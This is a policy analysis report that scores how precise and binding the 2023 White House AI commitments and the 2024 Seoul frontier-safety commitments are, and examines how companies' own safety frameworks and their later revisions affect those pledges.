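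The fifth commitment, on AI-generated audio and images, is the most detailed. Companies will develop watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or provenance data (a record of where a file came from). The mark should contain an identifier for the model or service, but not for the user. Content that is easy to tell from reality and the default voices of AI assistants are exempt. The provision still scores only 2 for precision, because each company decides what counts as "robust" and when marking begins. The the commitment covers systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", but sets no date for developing one. A second coder might reasonably give the provision a 3.

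Companies also promise tools or APIs (interfaces that other software can use) to detect content from their own systems. They promise to work with the rest of the industry "as appropriate" towards a common technical framework.

The sixth commitment is to publish a report on each significant new model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable uses. The promise to publish test results is weaker, because the reports "should" include them and companies need to disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible. "Should" can express either a requirement or a recommendation, and the coding rule for ambiguous wording is to count the weaker reading, so this provision scores 0 for obligation. The first commitment contains a firm promise to disclose red-teaming procedures. A company could therefore describe how it tests its models but withhold the results. The White House preamble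 went further than the companies did, listing "making the results of those assessments public" among their duties.

In the seventh commitment, companies agree to prioritise research on societal risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and make several general promises about safety. In the eighth, they agree to support education and training, help citizens understand AI, and support the development of frontier AI that "can help" with society's greatest challenges. A general-purpose model can help with almost anything, so a company could meet this last promise with its ordinary products.

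The table quotes the words in the July text that each score is based on. Companies promise safety research under both the first and seventh commitments, but the table counts it only once.

| Commitment | Provision | Deciding words | Precision | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Red-team major releases | "commit to"; "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" | 2 | 3 |
| | Cover five kinds of risk | "will ensure"; "significant attention" | 2 | 3 |
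| | Advance safety research | "commit to advancing ongoing research" | 2 | 3 |
| | Disclose testing procedures | "commit to publicly disclosing" | 2 | 3 |
| 2. Information sharing | Share information about risks | "Work toward" | 2 | 1 |
| | Establish or join a forum | "commit to"; "forum or mechanism" | 2 | 3 |
| | Engage with governments and others | "will engage closely"; "as appropriate" | 1 | 2 |
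| 3. Weight security | Limit access to weights | "whose job function requires it" | 3 | 3 |
| | Detect insider threats | "robust insider threat detection program" | 2 | 3 |
| | Store weights securely | "requires"; "appropriately secure" | 1 | 3 |
| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward reports of flaws | "commit to establishing"; "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Provenance and watermarking | Mark audio and visual content | "agree to develop robust mechanisms" | 2 | 3 |
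| | Build detection tools | "will also develop tools or APIs" | 2 | 3 |
| | Work on a common framework | "as appropriate towards developing" | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Public reporting | Report on significant releases | "commit to publish"; "significant" | 3 | 3 |
| | Include test results | "should include" | 2 | 0 |
| 7. Societal risks | Prioritise research on them | "Prioritize" | 1 | 3 |
| | Empower trust and safety teams | "commit generally to empowering" | 1 | 2 |
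| | Advance privacy | "generally"; "advancing privacy" | 1 | 2 |
| | Protect children | "generally"; "protecting children" | 1 | 2 |
| | Manage the risks of AI | "working to proactively manage" | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Society's challenges | Support useful AI development | "agree to support"; "can help" | 1 | 3 |
| | Support education and training | "commit to supporting initiatives" | 2 | 3 |
| | Help citizens understand AI | "helping citizens understand" | 1 | 3 |

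### Breaking the clearest promise and the vaguest

The promise to report on significant releases is the most precise in the text, because model releases are public and a report either exists or doesn't. A company would break the promise by releasing a plainly significant model within the scope of the commitments and publishing no report, or one that left out the model's limitations. Even then, it could describe the release as a minor update or, since the text sets no deadline, argue that the report was on its way. Requiring a report by the day of release for every model above a stated size would raise the score to 4.

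The other provision that scores 3 limits access to model weights. A company would break it by giving access to an employee whose job clearly did not require it.

The vaguest wording is in the seventh commitment, where companies "commit generally" to a series of good causes. Wang and colleagues, who turned the commitments into yes-or-no tests to grade companies, called this sentence the clearest example of vagueness. They pointed out that protecting children could mean tasks as different as stopping a model from generating abuse material and monitoring how young children use chatbots.

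A company would clearly break the promise to protect children only if it did almost nothing. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though they noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promise contains no standard for weighing the partnerships against the encryption. It scores 1 for precision because a company that took no steps at all would have fallen short.

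"Generally" also affects obligation. It could mean "in general terms", which would only make the promise vaguer, or "in most cases", which would let a company make exceptions. Under the rule for ambiguous wording, the weaker promise again applies, so these provisions score 2.

The sentence ends with a promise of "working to proactively manage the risks of AI" for the sake of its benefits. The promise specifies no risk or action. A company that had terms of use, or only planned to write them, could claim to be working on it. No conduct would clearly break the promise, so it scores 0 for precision. Wang and colleagues derived four tests from the rest of the sentence but none from this part.

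### What changed in September

The version that eight more companies signed in September 2023 is less binding, partly because the White House added an opening statement about companies' different roles. The addition made sense, since some of the new signatories mostly did not build models and had few weights to protect. But the text doesn't match roles to commitments, so each company can decide which ones are its responsibility. Because this condition applies to every provision, it lowers all sixteen obligation scores of 3 to 2.

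The September version also requires companies to attend to the five kinds of risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company could skip self-replication tests for a model it considered too weak to copy itself. Other additions matter less than they seem to. For example, the forum can now help companies share information only in ways consistent with their "contractual obligations", but the July text did not oblige companies to share information through the forum anyway.

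### Which models the commitments cover

The July text limits five of the commitments (red-teaming, weight security, third-party reporting, watermarking and public reporting) to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It names GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as examples of that frontier.

The September text compares a model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This suited the new signatories. A company well behind OpenAI could have released new models for years without surpassing GPT-4, but the September text would cover its next flagship model.

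In both versions, "current" could refer to the date the company signed or the date it releases a model. The July version names specific models, which makes the signing date the more likely reading. The September version names none, so its meaning is less certain.

An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a single number could measure a model's overall power. When companies A and B sign, A's best model scores 100, the highest in the industry, and B's best scores 60. They then make four releases, in this order.

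| Release | July text, compared at signing | July text, compared at release | September text, compared at signing | September text, compared at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A releases a new flagship that scores 120 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A releases a cheaper model that scores 105 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| B releases a model that scores 70, after building one that scores 85 and keeping it for internal use | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
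| B releases a model that scores 90 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

If the July text compares new models with the frontier at signing, the commitments cover more releases every year, because even cheap models eventually pass that frontier. If it compares them with the frontier at the time of release, it covers only models that beat everything else on the market, so a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to red-team a release.

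The third row of the table depends on the word "produced" in the September text, which means an unreleased model can count as the company's best. If the baseline changes as the company builds better models, the company can exclude a release from the commitments by first building a stronger model and keeping it in-house.

Neither text provides a real measure of overall power, and a new model may be better at programming but worse at languages. The company makes the comparison itself. The precision scores above assume that the July comparison is fixed at signing, which makes most cases easy to decide. If the comparison changed over time, the two provisions that score 3 would have a second important term left open, and their scores would fall to 2.

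### When the commitments end

In both versions, companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In the obligation scores, this clause counts as a limit on how long the promises last. A stricter coder could apply "intend" to every provision, and then none would score more than 1.

The text also does not specify whose regulations would trigger the clause, or whether a rule on one issue would end all eight commitments, only the one covering that issue, or none.

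President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the first event that could have ended the companies' promise to work toward information sharing. It required companies building the most powerful systems to share details with the government before release, and this requirement remained in effect until January 20, 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). President Trump rescinded the order that day, which ended the requirement to share safety test results, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. If the order did end the promise, nothing in the text of the commitments would have revived it after the order was rescinded.

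Wang and colleagues write that the commitments "were not undone" when Trump revoked the order. But the new administration could still stop pressing companies about them. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that he expected much less pressure on companies to be open about their models.

Anthropic, one of the signatories, had removed the White House commitments from its website by March 2025, according to a Midas Project finding reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the company still intended to honour them. They were back on the site by August 28, 2025, when Anthropic updated its page on voluntary pledges, which lists them. That page matches the company's practices to specific pledges, but it matches none to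 the White House commitments of 2023.

State law may now have triggered part of the clause. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and with other regulations. The framework covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights, which the first and third commitments also cover. If state rules count, a company could argue that those two promises have ended, at least in part. The argument would be weaker for the promises on children or society's greatest challenges.

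Federal regulation to replace the 2023 commitments looks distant. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported in September 2026 that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had just signed a new White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits, with no announced means of enforcement. All of them except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Because the new pledge is not a regulation, it does not trigger the expiry clause, and the 2023 commitments continue alongside it for those five companies.

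## How precise and how binding are the Seoul commitments of 2024?

The companies that signed at Seoul promised more definite actions than those in the White House text of July 2023. But many of those actions are writing plans, and each company decides for itself how dangerous a model must be before it has to stop. Both texts have 24 provisions. In the Seoul text, thirteen score 3 for obligation and eight score 0, compared with sixteen and one in the White House text. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit scores 4 for precision, which no White House provision does.

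These scores are this report's own, and a single coder again assigned them.

### The three outcomes and eight paragraphs

The first outcome is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". Under it, they promise to assess risks (paragraph I), set thresholds (II), describe their safeguards (III), set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold (IV) and keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). The second outcome is accountability, which covers internal governance (VI). The third is openness, which covers what companies tell the public (VII) and how they explain the role of outsiders (VIII).

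According to AGORA's copy of the text, the commitments apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They therefore cover a model that only equals the best, which the July White House text does not. A company well behind the leaders may have no such model, and the commitments would then require it to have a framework but not to do risk assessments.

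The table omits the general promises to act "responsibly" and to adhere to paragraphs I to V, because neither requires a separate action. It also omits the list of best practices, which repeats little more than the headings of the White House commitments. The list drops the two most precise provisions in the White House text, the rule about which staff may access model weights and the requirement for a report on each significant release. Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had never signed the White House commitments, so they accepted only this vaguer version.

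| Paragraph | Provision | Deciding words | Precision | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework | "undertake"; "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" | 4 | 3 |
| | Explain changes of approach | "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons" | 3 | 3 |
| I | Assess risks before deployment | "including before deploying" | 2 | 3 |
| | Assess risks before and during training | "as appropriate" | 2 | 2 |
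| | Consider capabilities, context and safeguards | "should consider" | 2 | 0 |
| | Consider evaluation results | "should also consider"; "as appropriate" | 2 | 0 |
| II | Set thresholds | "Set out thresholds"; "deemed intolerable" | 2 | 3 |
| | Check models against them | "Assess whether these thresholds have been breached" | 2 | 3 |
| | Take input from trusted actors | "should be defined with input" | 2 | 0 |
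| | Align with international agreements | "should align" | 1 | 0 |
| | Explain thresholds and give examples | "should also be accompanied"; "specific examples" | 3 | 0 |
| | Make thresholds testable | "should be possible to assess" | 2 | 0 |
| III | Describe safeguards | "Articulate how" | 2 | 3 |
| IV | Set out processes for models that reach a threshold | "explicit processes they intend to follow" | 2 | 3 |
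| | Include a rule for continuing | "only if they assess" | 2 | 3 |
| | Stop if safeguards cannot work | "commit not to"; "if mitigations cannot be applied" | 2 | 2 |
| V | Invest in these abilities | "Continually invest" | 2 | 3 |
| | Monitor safeguards | "should include processes" | 2 | 0 |
| | Contribute to and consider best practice | "will contribute to and take into account" | 1 | 3 |
| VI | Develop internal governance | "developing and continuously reviewing" | 2 | 3 |
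| | Assign roles and resources | "sufficient resources" | 2 | 3 |
| VII | Be open about implementation | "except insofar as" | 2 | 2 |
| | Share more with trusted actors | "should still share"; "as appropriate" | 2 | 0 |
| VIII | Explain the role of outsiders | "how, if at all" | 3 | 3 |

Some of these scores are open to dispute. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked which companies already complied with the paragraphs, but marked V and VI "too meta to evaluate". Most provisions in those two paragraphs score 2 for precision here because a company that invested nothing, or put nobody in charge, would clearly have broken them.

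Paragraphs III and IV mostly require companies to describe what they will do. A company has to set out processes that it "intends" to follow, but paragraph VI requires it to adhere only to the Seoul commitments, not to everything in its own framework. A company that published a sensible process in good faith and later ignored it would still have kept its promise to set one out. The exception is the last sentence of paragraph IV, which is a promise about conduct.

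### The promise to stop

In the Seoul commitments, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where mitigations (safeguards that reduce risk) cannot keep risks below the thresholds. The White House text contains no similar commitment. In the UK government's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models where they present extreme risks".

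The phrase "commit not to" is as firm as a public pledge can be, and on its own would score 3 for obligation. The commitment scores 2 because it is conditional on whether safeguards can work, which the company itself judges. Precision also scores 2, because each company sets its own thresholds, the most important term in the text.

The text of the Seoul commitments contains no specific thresholds agreed between companies, although Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* referred to "specific agreed-upon thresholds". Tech Monitor correctly reported that companies had not agreed on a common definition. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), described the thresholds as risks that each company itself would deem intolerable. Governments had no shared thresholds either, but on the last day of the summit, 27 countries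 and the EU said they aimed to develop some.

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, illustrate how differently companies can define intolerable risk. Alder runs trials in which biology students try to plan the production of a known pathogen, some with its model and some with only the internet. It considers the risk intolerable if the model raises the success rate by ten percentage points or more. Birch considers a risk intolerable if its own staff estimate that releasing the model would probably kill a million people.

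The companies then build identical models. In Alder's trial, the model raises the success rate from the internet group's 20% to 45%. The best available safeguards reduce this to 35%, which is still 15 points above the internet group, so Alder has to abandon the model. Birch's staff put the chance of a million deaths at 1%. That implies at least 10,000 deaths on average, but a 1% chance is far below Birch's threshold, so Birch releases the model without safeguards.

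Both companies have kept the promise to stop. The promise has no depth for Birch, which will never have to act on it because no sane company would release a model that it expected to kill a million people.

The rest of paragraph II would not prevent this. Birch could ask a professor for input, publish an explanation and give an example of an intolerable situation. A footnote allows companies to define thresholds by estimates of risk. The better objection is that Birch is not managing risk "effectively", which the first outcome requires. That is a fair reading, but the text doesn't appoint anyone to judge whether a company meets that standard.

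Other words in the sentence are also open to interpretation. A company must stop if mitigations "cannot" be applied, so one that has not finished building its safeguards could argue that it can still apply them. The promise not to develop a dangerous model depends on noticing the danger during development, but companies have to assess risks during training only "as appropriate". A company that first tests a model after training it would discover the danger too late to avoid developing the model.

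Companies may also be unable to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. The Seoul text does not specify what companies should do in such cases. A company in doubt also has a financial reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic made this argument about its own earlier policy, which would have required expensive safeguards or even a pause if the company declared that a model had reached a higher threshold.

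Thresholds that companies set for themselves can still constrain them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) presents safety frameworks as a way for developers to commit to safety measures in advance. A company choosing a threshold today doesn't know which of its future products will reach it, and may choose more cautiously than it would with a finished model waiting for release. According to the forum post, it is also hard to set commitments about how high thresholds should be, so the two governments may have got as much as they could.

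But the text does not protect Alder from competition with Birch. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, others face market incentives to follow. If Birch weakened its standards, Alder would be tempted to raise its threshold.

### Changing the terms

The opening of the text would probably allow Alder to do that. Under it, companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve with the science, as long as companies publicly explain the changes. On a narrow reading, a company may revise its methods and thresholds, but the eight paragraphs still apply. On a wide reading, the paragraphs are themselves the approaches that may evolve, so a company could drop the promise to stop if it published its reasons.

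The difference matters for Anthropic, which signed at Seoul. In February 2026 it dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic explained that if it paused alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. On the wide reading, this is how the Seoul clause was meant to be used, while on the narrow reading Anthropic's Seoul promise to stop still applies, regardless of its own policy. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

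The table treats this clause, like the White House expiry clause, as a limit on how long the promises last, because a company is bound by its promises until it announces a change. A stricter coder could treat the clause as an exception that applies when the company decides it does. Eleven of the thirteen 3s for obligation would then fall to 2, and only the promises to publish a framework and to explain changes would stay at 3.

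The Seoul clause resembles the withdrawal clause in arms control treaties. Abbott and colleagues point out that the treaty clause weakens the obligation because each state judges for itself whether its withdrawal is justified, but that negotiators originally added it to limit what might have been seen as an unconditional right to leave. The Seoul clause has the same two effects. Any company can abandon a voluntary pledge, but a signatory that does so without giving public reasons also breaks its promise to give them.

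### "Should" and "as appropriate"

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the commitments but lowers only one score, the one for assessing risks before and during training. The other three uses are in sentences that already score 0 for obligation because their verb is "should".

Eight provisions use "should", which weakens them. The case for reading the word as a recommendation is stronger here than in the White House text, because the drafters used both "should" and "will" in paragraph V: investment "should" include processes for monitoring safeguards, but companies "will" contribute to best practice.

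Most provisions that would involve outsiders use the weaker word "should". Companies "should" consider the results of outside evaluations, take input on thresholds and share confidential details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Paragraph VIII is firm, but it only requires a company to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a statement that nobody is involved would satisfy it. A company could keep every firm promise in the eight paragraphs without letting anyone outside test a model. The list of best practices does include external red-teaming, but it doesn't specify how much.

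Paragraph VII contains the two explicit exceptions. Companies will be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The first exception is useful because a detailed account of how a model helped plan a biological attack could help an attacker. It is unclear whether the wording about disproportionate degree also applies to this exception. If it doesn't, any increase in risk would justify secrecy.

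Under the commercial exception in the Seoul commitments, the company itself weighs its losses against the public's gain. Tests like this can work when someone else applies them. The European human rights convention lets states restrict some rights when "necessary in a democratic society", and Abbott and colleagues note that a court supervises those exceptions. The July White House text lets companies withhold evaluations that would be irresponsible to publish, but it has no exception for commercial secrets.

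### The one deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework has no such exceptions. The deadline was the summit in France, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it published something in time. The remaining questions are narrow, such as whether a framework published on the summit's second day would have been late. The deadline left only three days for the four companies whose signatures MLex reported on February 7.

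The score of 4 applies only to publishing a framework, since other provisions cover its contents. A company could have met the deadline with a document that contained little detail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found no capability thresholds in three of the twelve published policies. This does not prove a breach, because the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, for example by how people will use a model. The most precise requirement for a framework's contents is that thresholds come with an explanation and specific examples, but its verb is "should".

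### Comparing the two texts

The White House text is firmer than the Seoul text about particular protections. Its signatories promise to limit who can access unreleased model weights, whereas paragraph III of the Seoul text only requires companies to describe how they will secure those weights. The White House text also names five kinds of risk that companies must test for, including self-replication. The Seoul text refers only to "severe risks", so a company could leave self-replication out of its framework without clearly breaking its commitments.

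The Seoul text is stricter than the White House commitments about when companies must act. It requires them to assess risks before they deploy a model, whereas the White House commitments would let a company release a model before it finished testing. The Seoul commitments also cover developing models, not just releasing them, and have no clause that ends them when regulation takes effect. The ten companies that signed both texts are expected to keep both sets of promises.

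The next table shows how many provisions received each score.

| Score | Precision, White House | Precision, Seoul | Obligation, White House | Obligation, Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Seoul text is more precise than the White House text, with an average score of 2.13 against 1.67, but less binding, at 1.88 against 2.46. Averaging the precision and obligation scores together hides this difference, because the combined scores are almost the same, at 2.00 for Seoul and 2.06 for the White House. Even the separate averages give the promise to stop the same weight as the promise to consider best practice.

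Removing weaker provisions can also raise a text's average. If the drafters had deleted all eight "should" provisions, the Seoul text's average for obligation would have risen from 1.88 to 2.81, well above the White House text's. Companies' firm promises would have stayed the same, but the text would no longer have advised them to consult outsiders and explain their thresholds.

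## Do the companies' own safety frameworks make the Seoul pledge deeper?

The Seoul text leaves most of its substance to the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, so its promises to assess risks, set thresholds and stop are only as precise as each company's framework. A good framework can make the pledge much more precise, but not much more binding, because the company can rewrite the framework.

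A company's framework can be more precise than the Seoul pledge about when to assess risk. The Seoul signatories promise to assess models during training only "as appropriate". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set two triggers for a full assessment. One was a fourfold increase over the last fully assessed model in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with better algorithms. The other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. This rule would score 4 for precision, compared with 2 for the Seoul provision.

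### How many signatories have published a framework

The count of published frameworks, twelve out of twenty in March 2025, had not risen by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. METR counts neither, because the Seoul pledge was to publish a framework for severe risks. A more lenient reader could include both, which would bring the number of signatories with published frameworks to fourteen.

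Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) still had no safety framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute and a panel of experts grade nine AI companies.

By METR's count, 40% of the signatories broke the most precise promise in the Seoul text. Some may have signed without intending to write a framework, and others may have found it harder than they expected. Because these companies have not set thresholds, their promise to stop does not apply at any level of risk.

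### What the SaferAI study found

The most detailed assessment of the twelve published frameworks comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each one against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it would measure that. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

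The team graded each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that covers it partially with few details gets 25%, and one that covers it in substantial detail gets 75%. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". The team weighted the criteria by how important it judged them to be.

One researcher made the initial judgements for three of the dimensions and another for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This process makes the scores more consistent, but it does not show how closely independent scorers would agree. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations, so readers can check them. It also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

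Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a hypothetical framework would get if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
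| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The highest scores were in governance, perhaps because companies can adopt practices from banks and airlines. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%.

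The top score was lowest for risk analysis, which may need methods that don't exist yet. No company set a measurable standard for how well its safeguards must work, such as the share of attempted jailbreaks that may succeed. Nine companies scored 0% on finding unfamiliar kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

The companies also define the harm they want to prevent very differently. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's framework covers misuse that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. xAI's lower figures aren't necessarily stricter, because neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept.

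Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague wording often makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its commitments. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which is consistent with either shutting the system down or leaving it running. Many thresholds depend on terms such as "meaningful uplift", with no indication of how much uplift is meaningful.

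This vagueness can be defended if a framework is mainly a tool for a company to learn how to manage new risks, because flexibility helps and rigid rules could distort the company's judgement. Stelling and colleagues accept that the current frameworks may suit this purpose, but find them much less suitable for holding companies to account.

### What the SaferAI scores miss about depth

The SaferAI study compares a framework with good practice in other industries, whereas depth is measured against what the company would have done anyway. A company can therefore score well by describing its existing practices in detail. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, for a nearly three-page description that named its encryption standards and its own key management service. If Amazon already protected its models this way, writing it down required very little of the company.

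A framework can also score low and still change what a company does. If Cohere had no process for assessing severe risks before it wrote its framework, even a framework that scored 8% may have required it to do something new. The study does not estimate what any company was doing beforehand, so it can't show whether Amazon or Cohere changed more.

The scores do not measure whether a threshold is set at a sensible level either, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They want companies to state their risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and no company scored above 10% for this. Birch, the invented company that tolerates any model unlikely to kill a million people, could easily score higher by writing that it will not accept more than a 50% chance of a million deaths. That limit is clear and measurable, but it would never stop Birch from releasing a model.

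Smaller developers may face a milder version of this problem. Stelling and colleagues consider five companies the leaders in capability, but other companies got the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation the researchers offer is that these other companies are under less pressure to carry out what they write. A company can easily make promises about models it may never build.

The SaferAI criteria are better than depth for finding missing safeguards, because a company that moves from no testing to poor testing has made a real change but may still release a dangerous model.

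The study's percentages also combine features that the five measures keep apart, so they don't show on their own how firmly a company has bound itself. xAI and OpenAI both scored 50% for their policies on pausing. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its highest threshold, but xAI's sentence about shutting down a system uses "may", which only permits the action, so it scores 0 for obligation.

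### How companies have revised their frameworks

A score applies only to the version of the framework that was assessed. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them since February. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2, from May 2025, so their score of 34% does not apply to the current policy.

xAI and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both made some of their promises weaker or less specific. The table quotes the wording before and after one change at each company, along with the change to Anthropic's policy on pausing. It scores the obligation in each version on the 0 to 4 scale.

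| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, telling law enforcement about threats | Notify "immediately" (February 2025) | "we may notify" (August 2025) | 3 to 0 |
| Google DeepMind, updating the argument that a model is safe | "will be updated through red-teaming" (version 2.0) | "may be updated if deemed necessary" (version 3.0) | 3 to 0 |
| Anthropic, holding back models without adequate safeguards | "not to train or deploy" them (version 2.2) | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its recommended safeguards (version 3.4) | 2 to 0 |

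xAI's revision also followed a model that would have crossed one of its proposed limits. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and the final framework in August left those thresholds out. The final version has numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute, but not for hacking.

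Google DeepMind's changes were more mixed. It removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, replacing a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". But its updated framework covers more subjects, including manipulation and models that the company uses only internally.

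Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's weaker wording. If they are right, both companies may have broken one of the firmest promises in the Seoul text, which was to explain changes of approach. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations when it removed its commitment to pause.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what its competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add only a little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version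 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision about risk relative to competitors.

The reasoning makes sense for an individual company. If an attacker can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a stricter company loses customers and protects few people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has noted that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

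But the same reasoning can lead the whole industry to lower its standards. Suppose three companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and one of them lets its rate fall to 90%. Attackers will move to that company's model, so the other two can argue that dropping to 90% too adds little risk. If the first company then falls to 80%, they can make the same argument again. Each company can defend every step, but the attackers' success rate has risen from 1% to 20%.

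These clauses reduce obligation because the company itself judges whether the exception applies. They also tend to reduce depth because they release the company when competition has made the promise hardest to keep.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy stated that its safety levels required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic still described version 2.2 of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had adequate measures in place.

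The clause about competitors weakens that promise, so it scores only 2 for obligation. Anthropic had also not yet specified the safeguards for its more dangerous thresholds, such as a model substantially helping a state's weapons programme, but planned to do so in a later update.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and Anthropic promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Whatever others do, it promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. It also has to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard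 commitments". Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

Anthropic's reason is a prediction that pausing alone would hand the lead to less responsible developers. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It adds that careful developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research.

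Critics think the change removes a limit just as it begins to matter. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, called it "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic AI risks. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no point at which anyone had to react. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped similar pledges. Reviewers on its panel described a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

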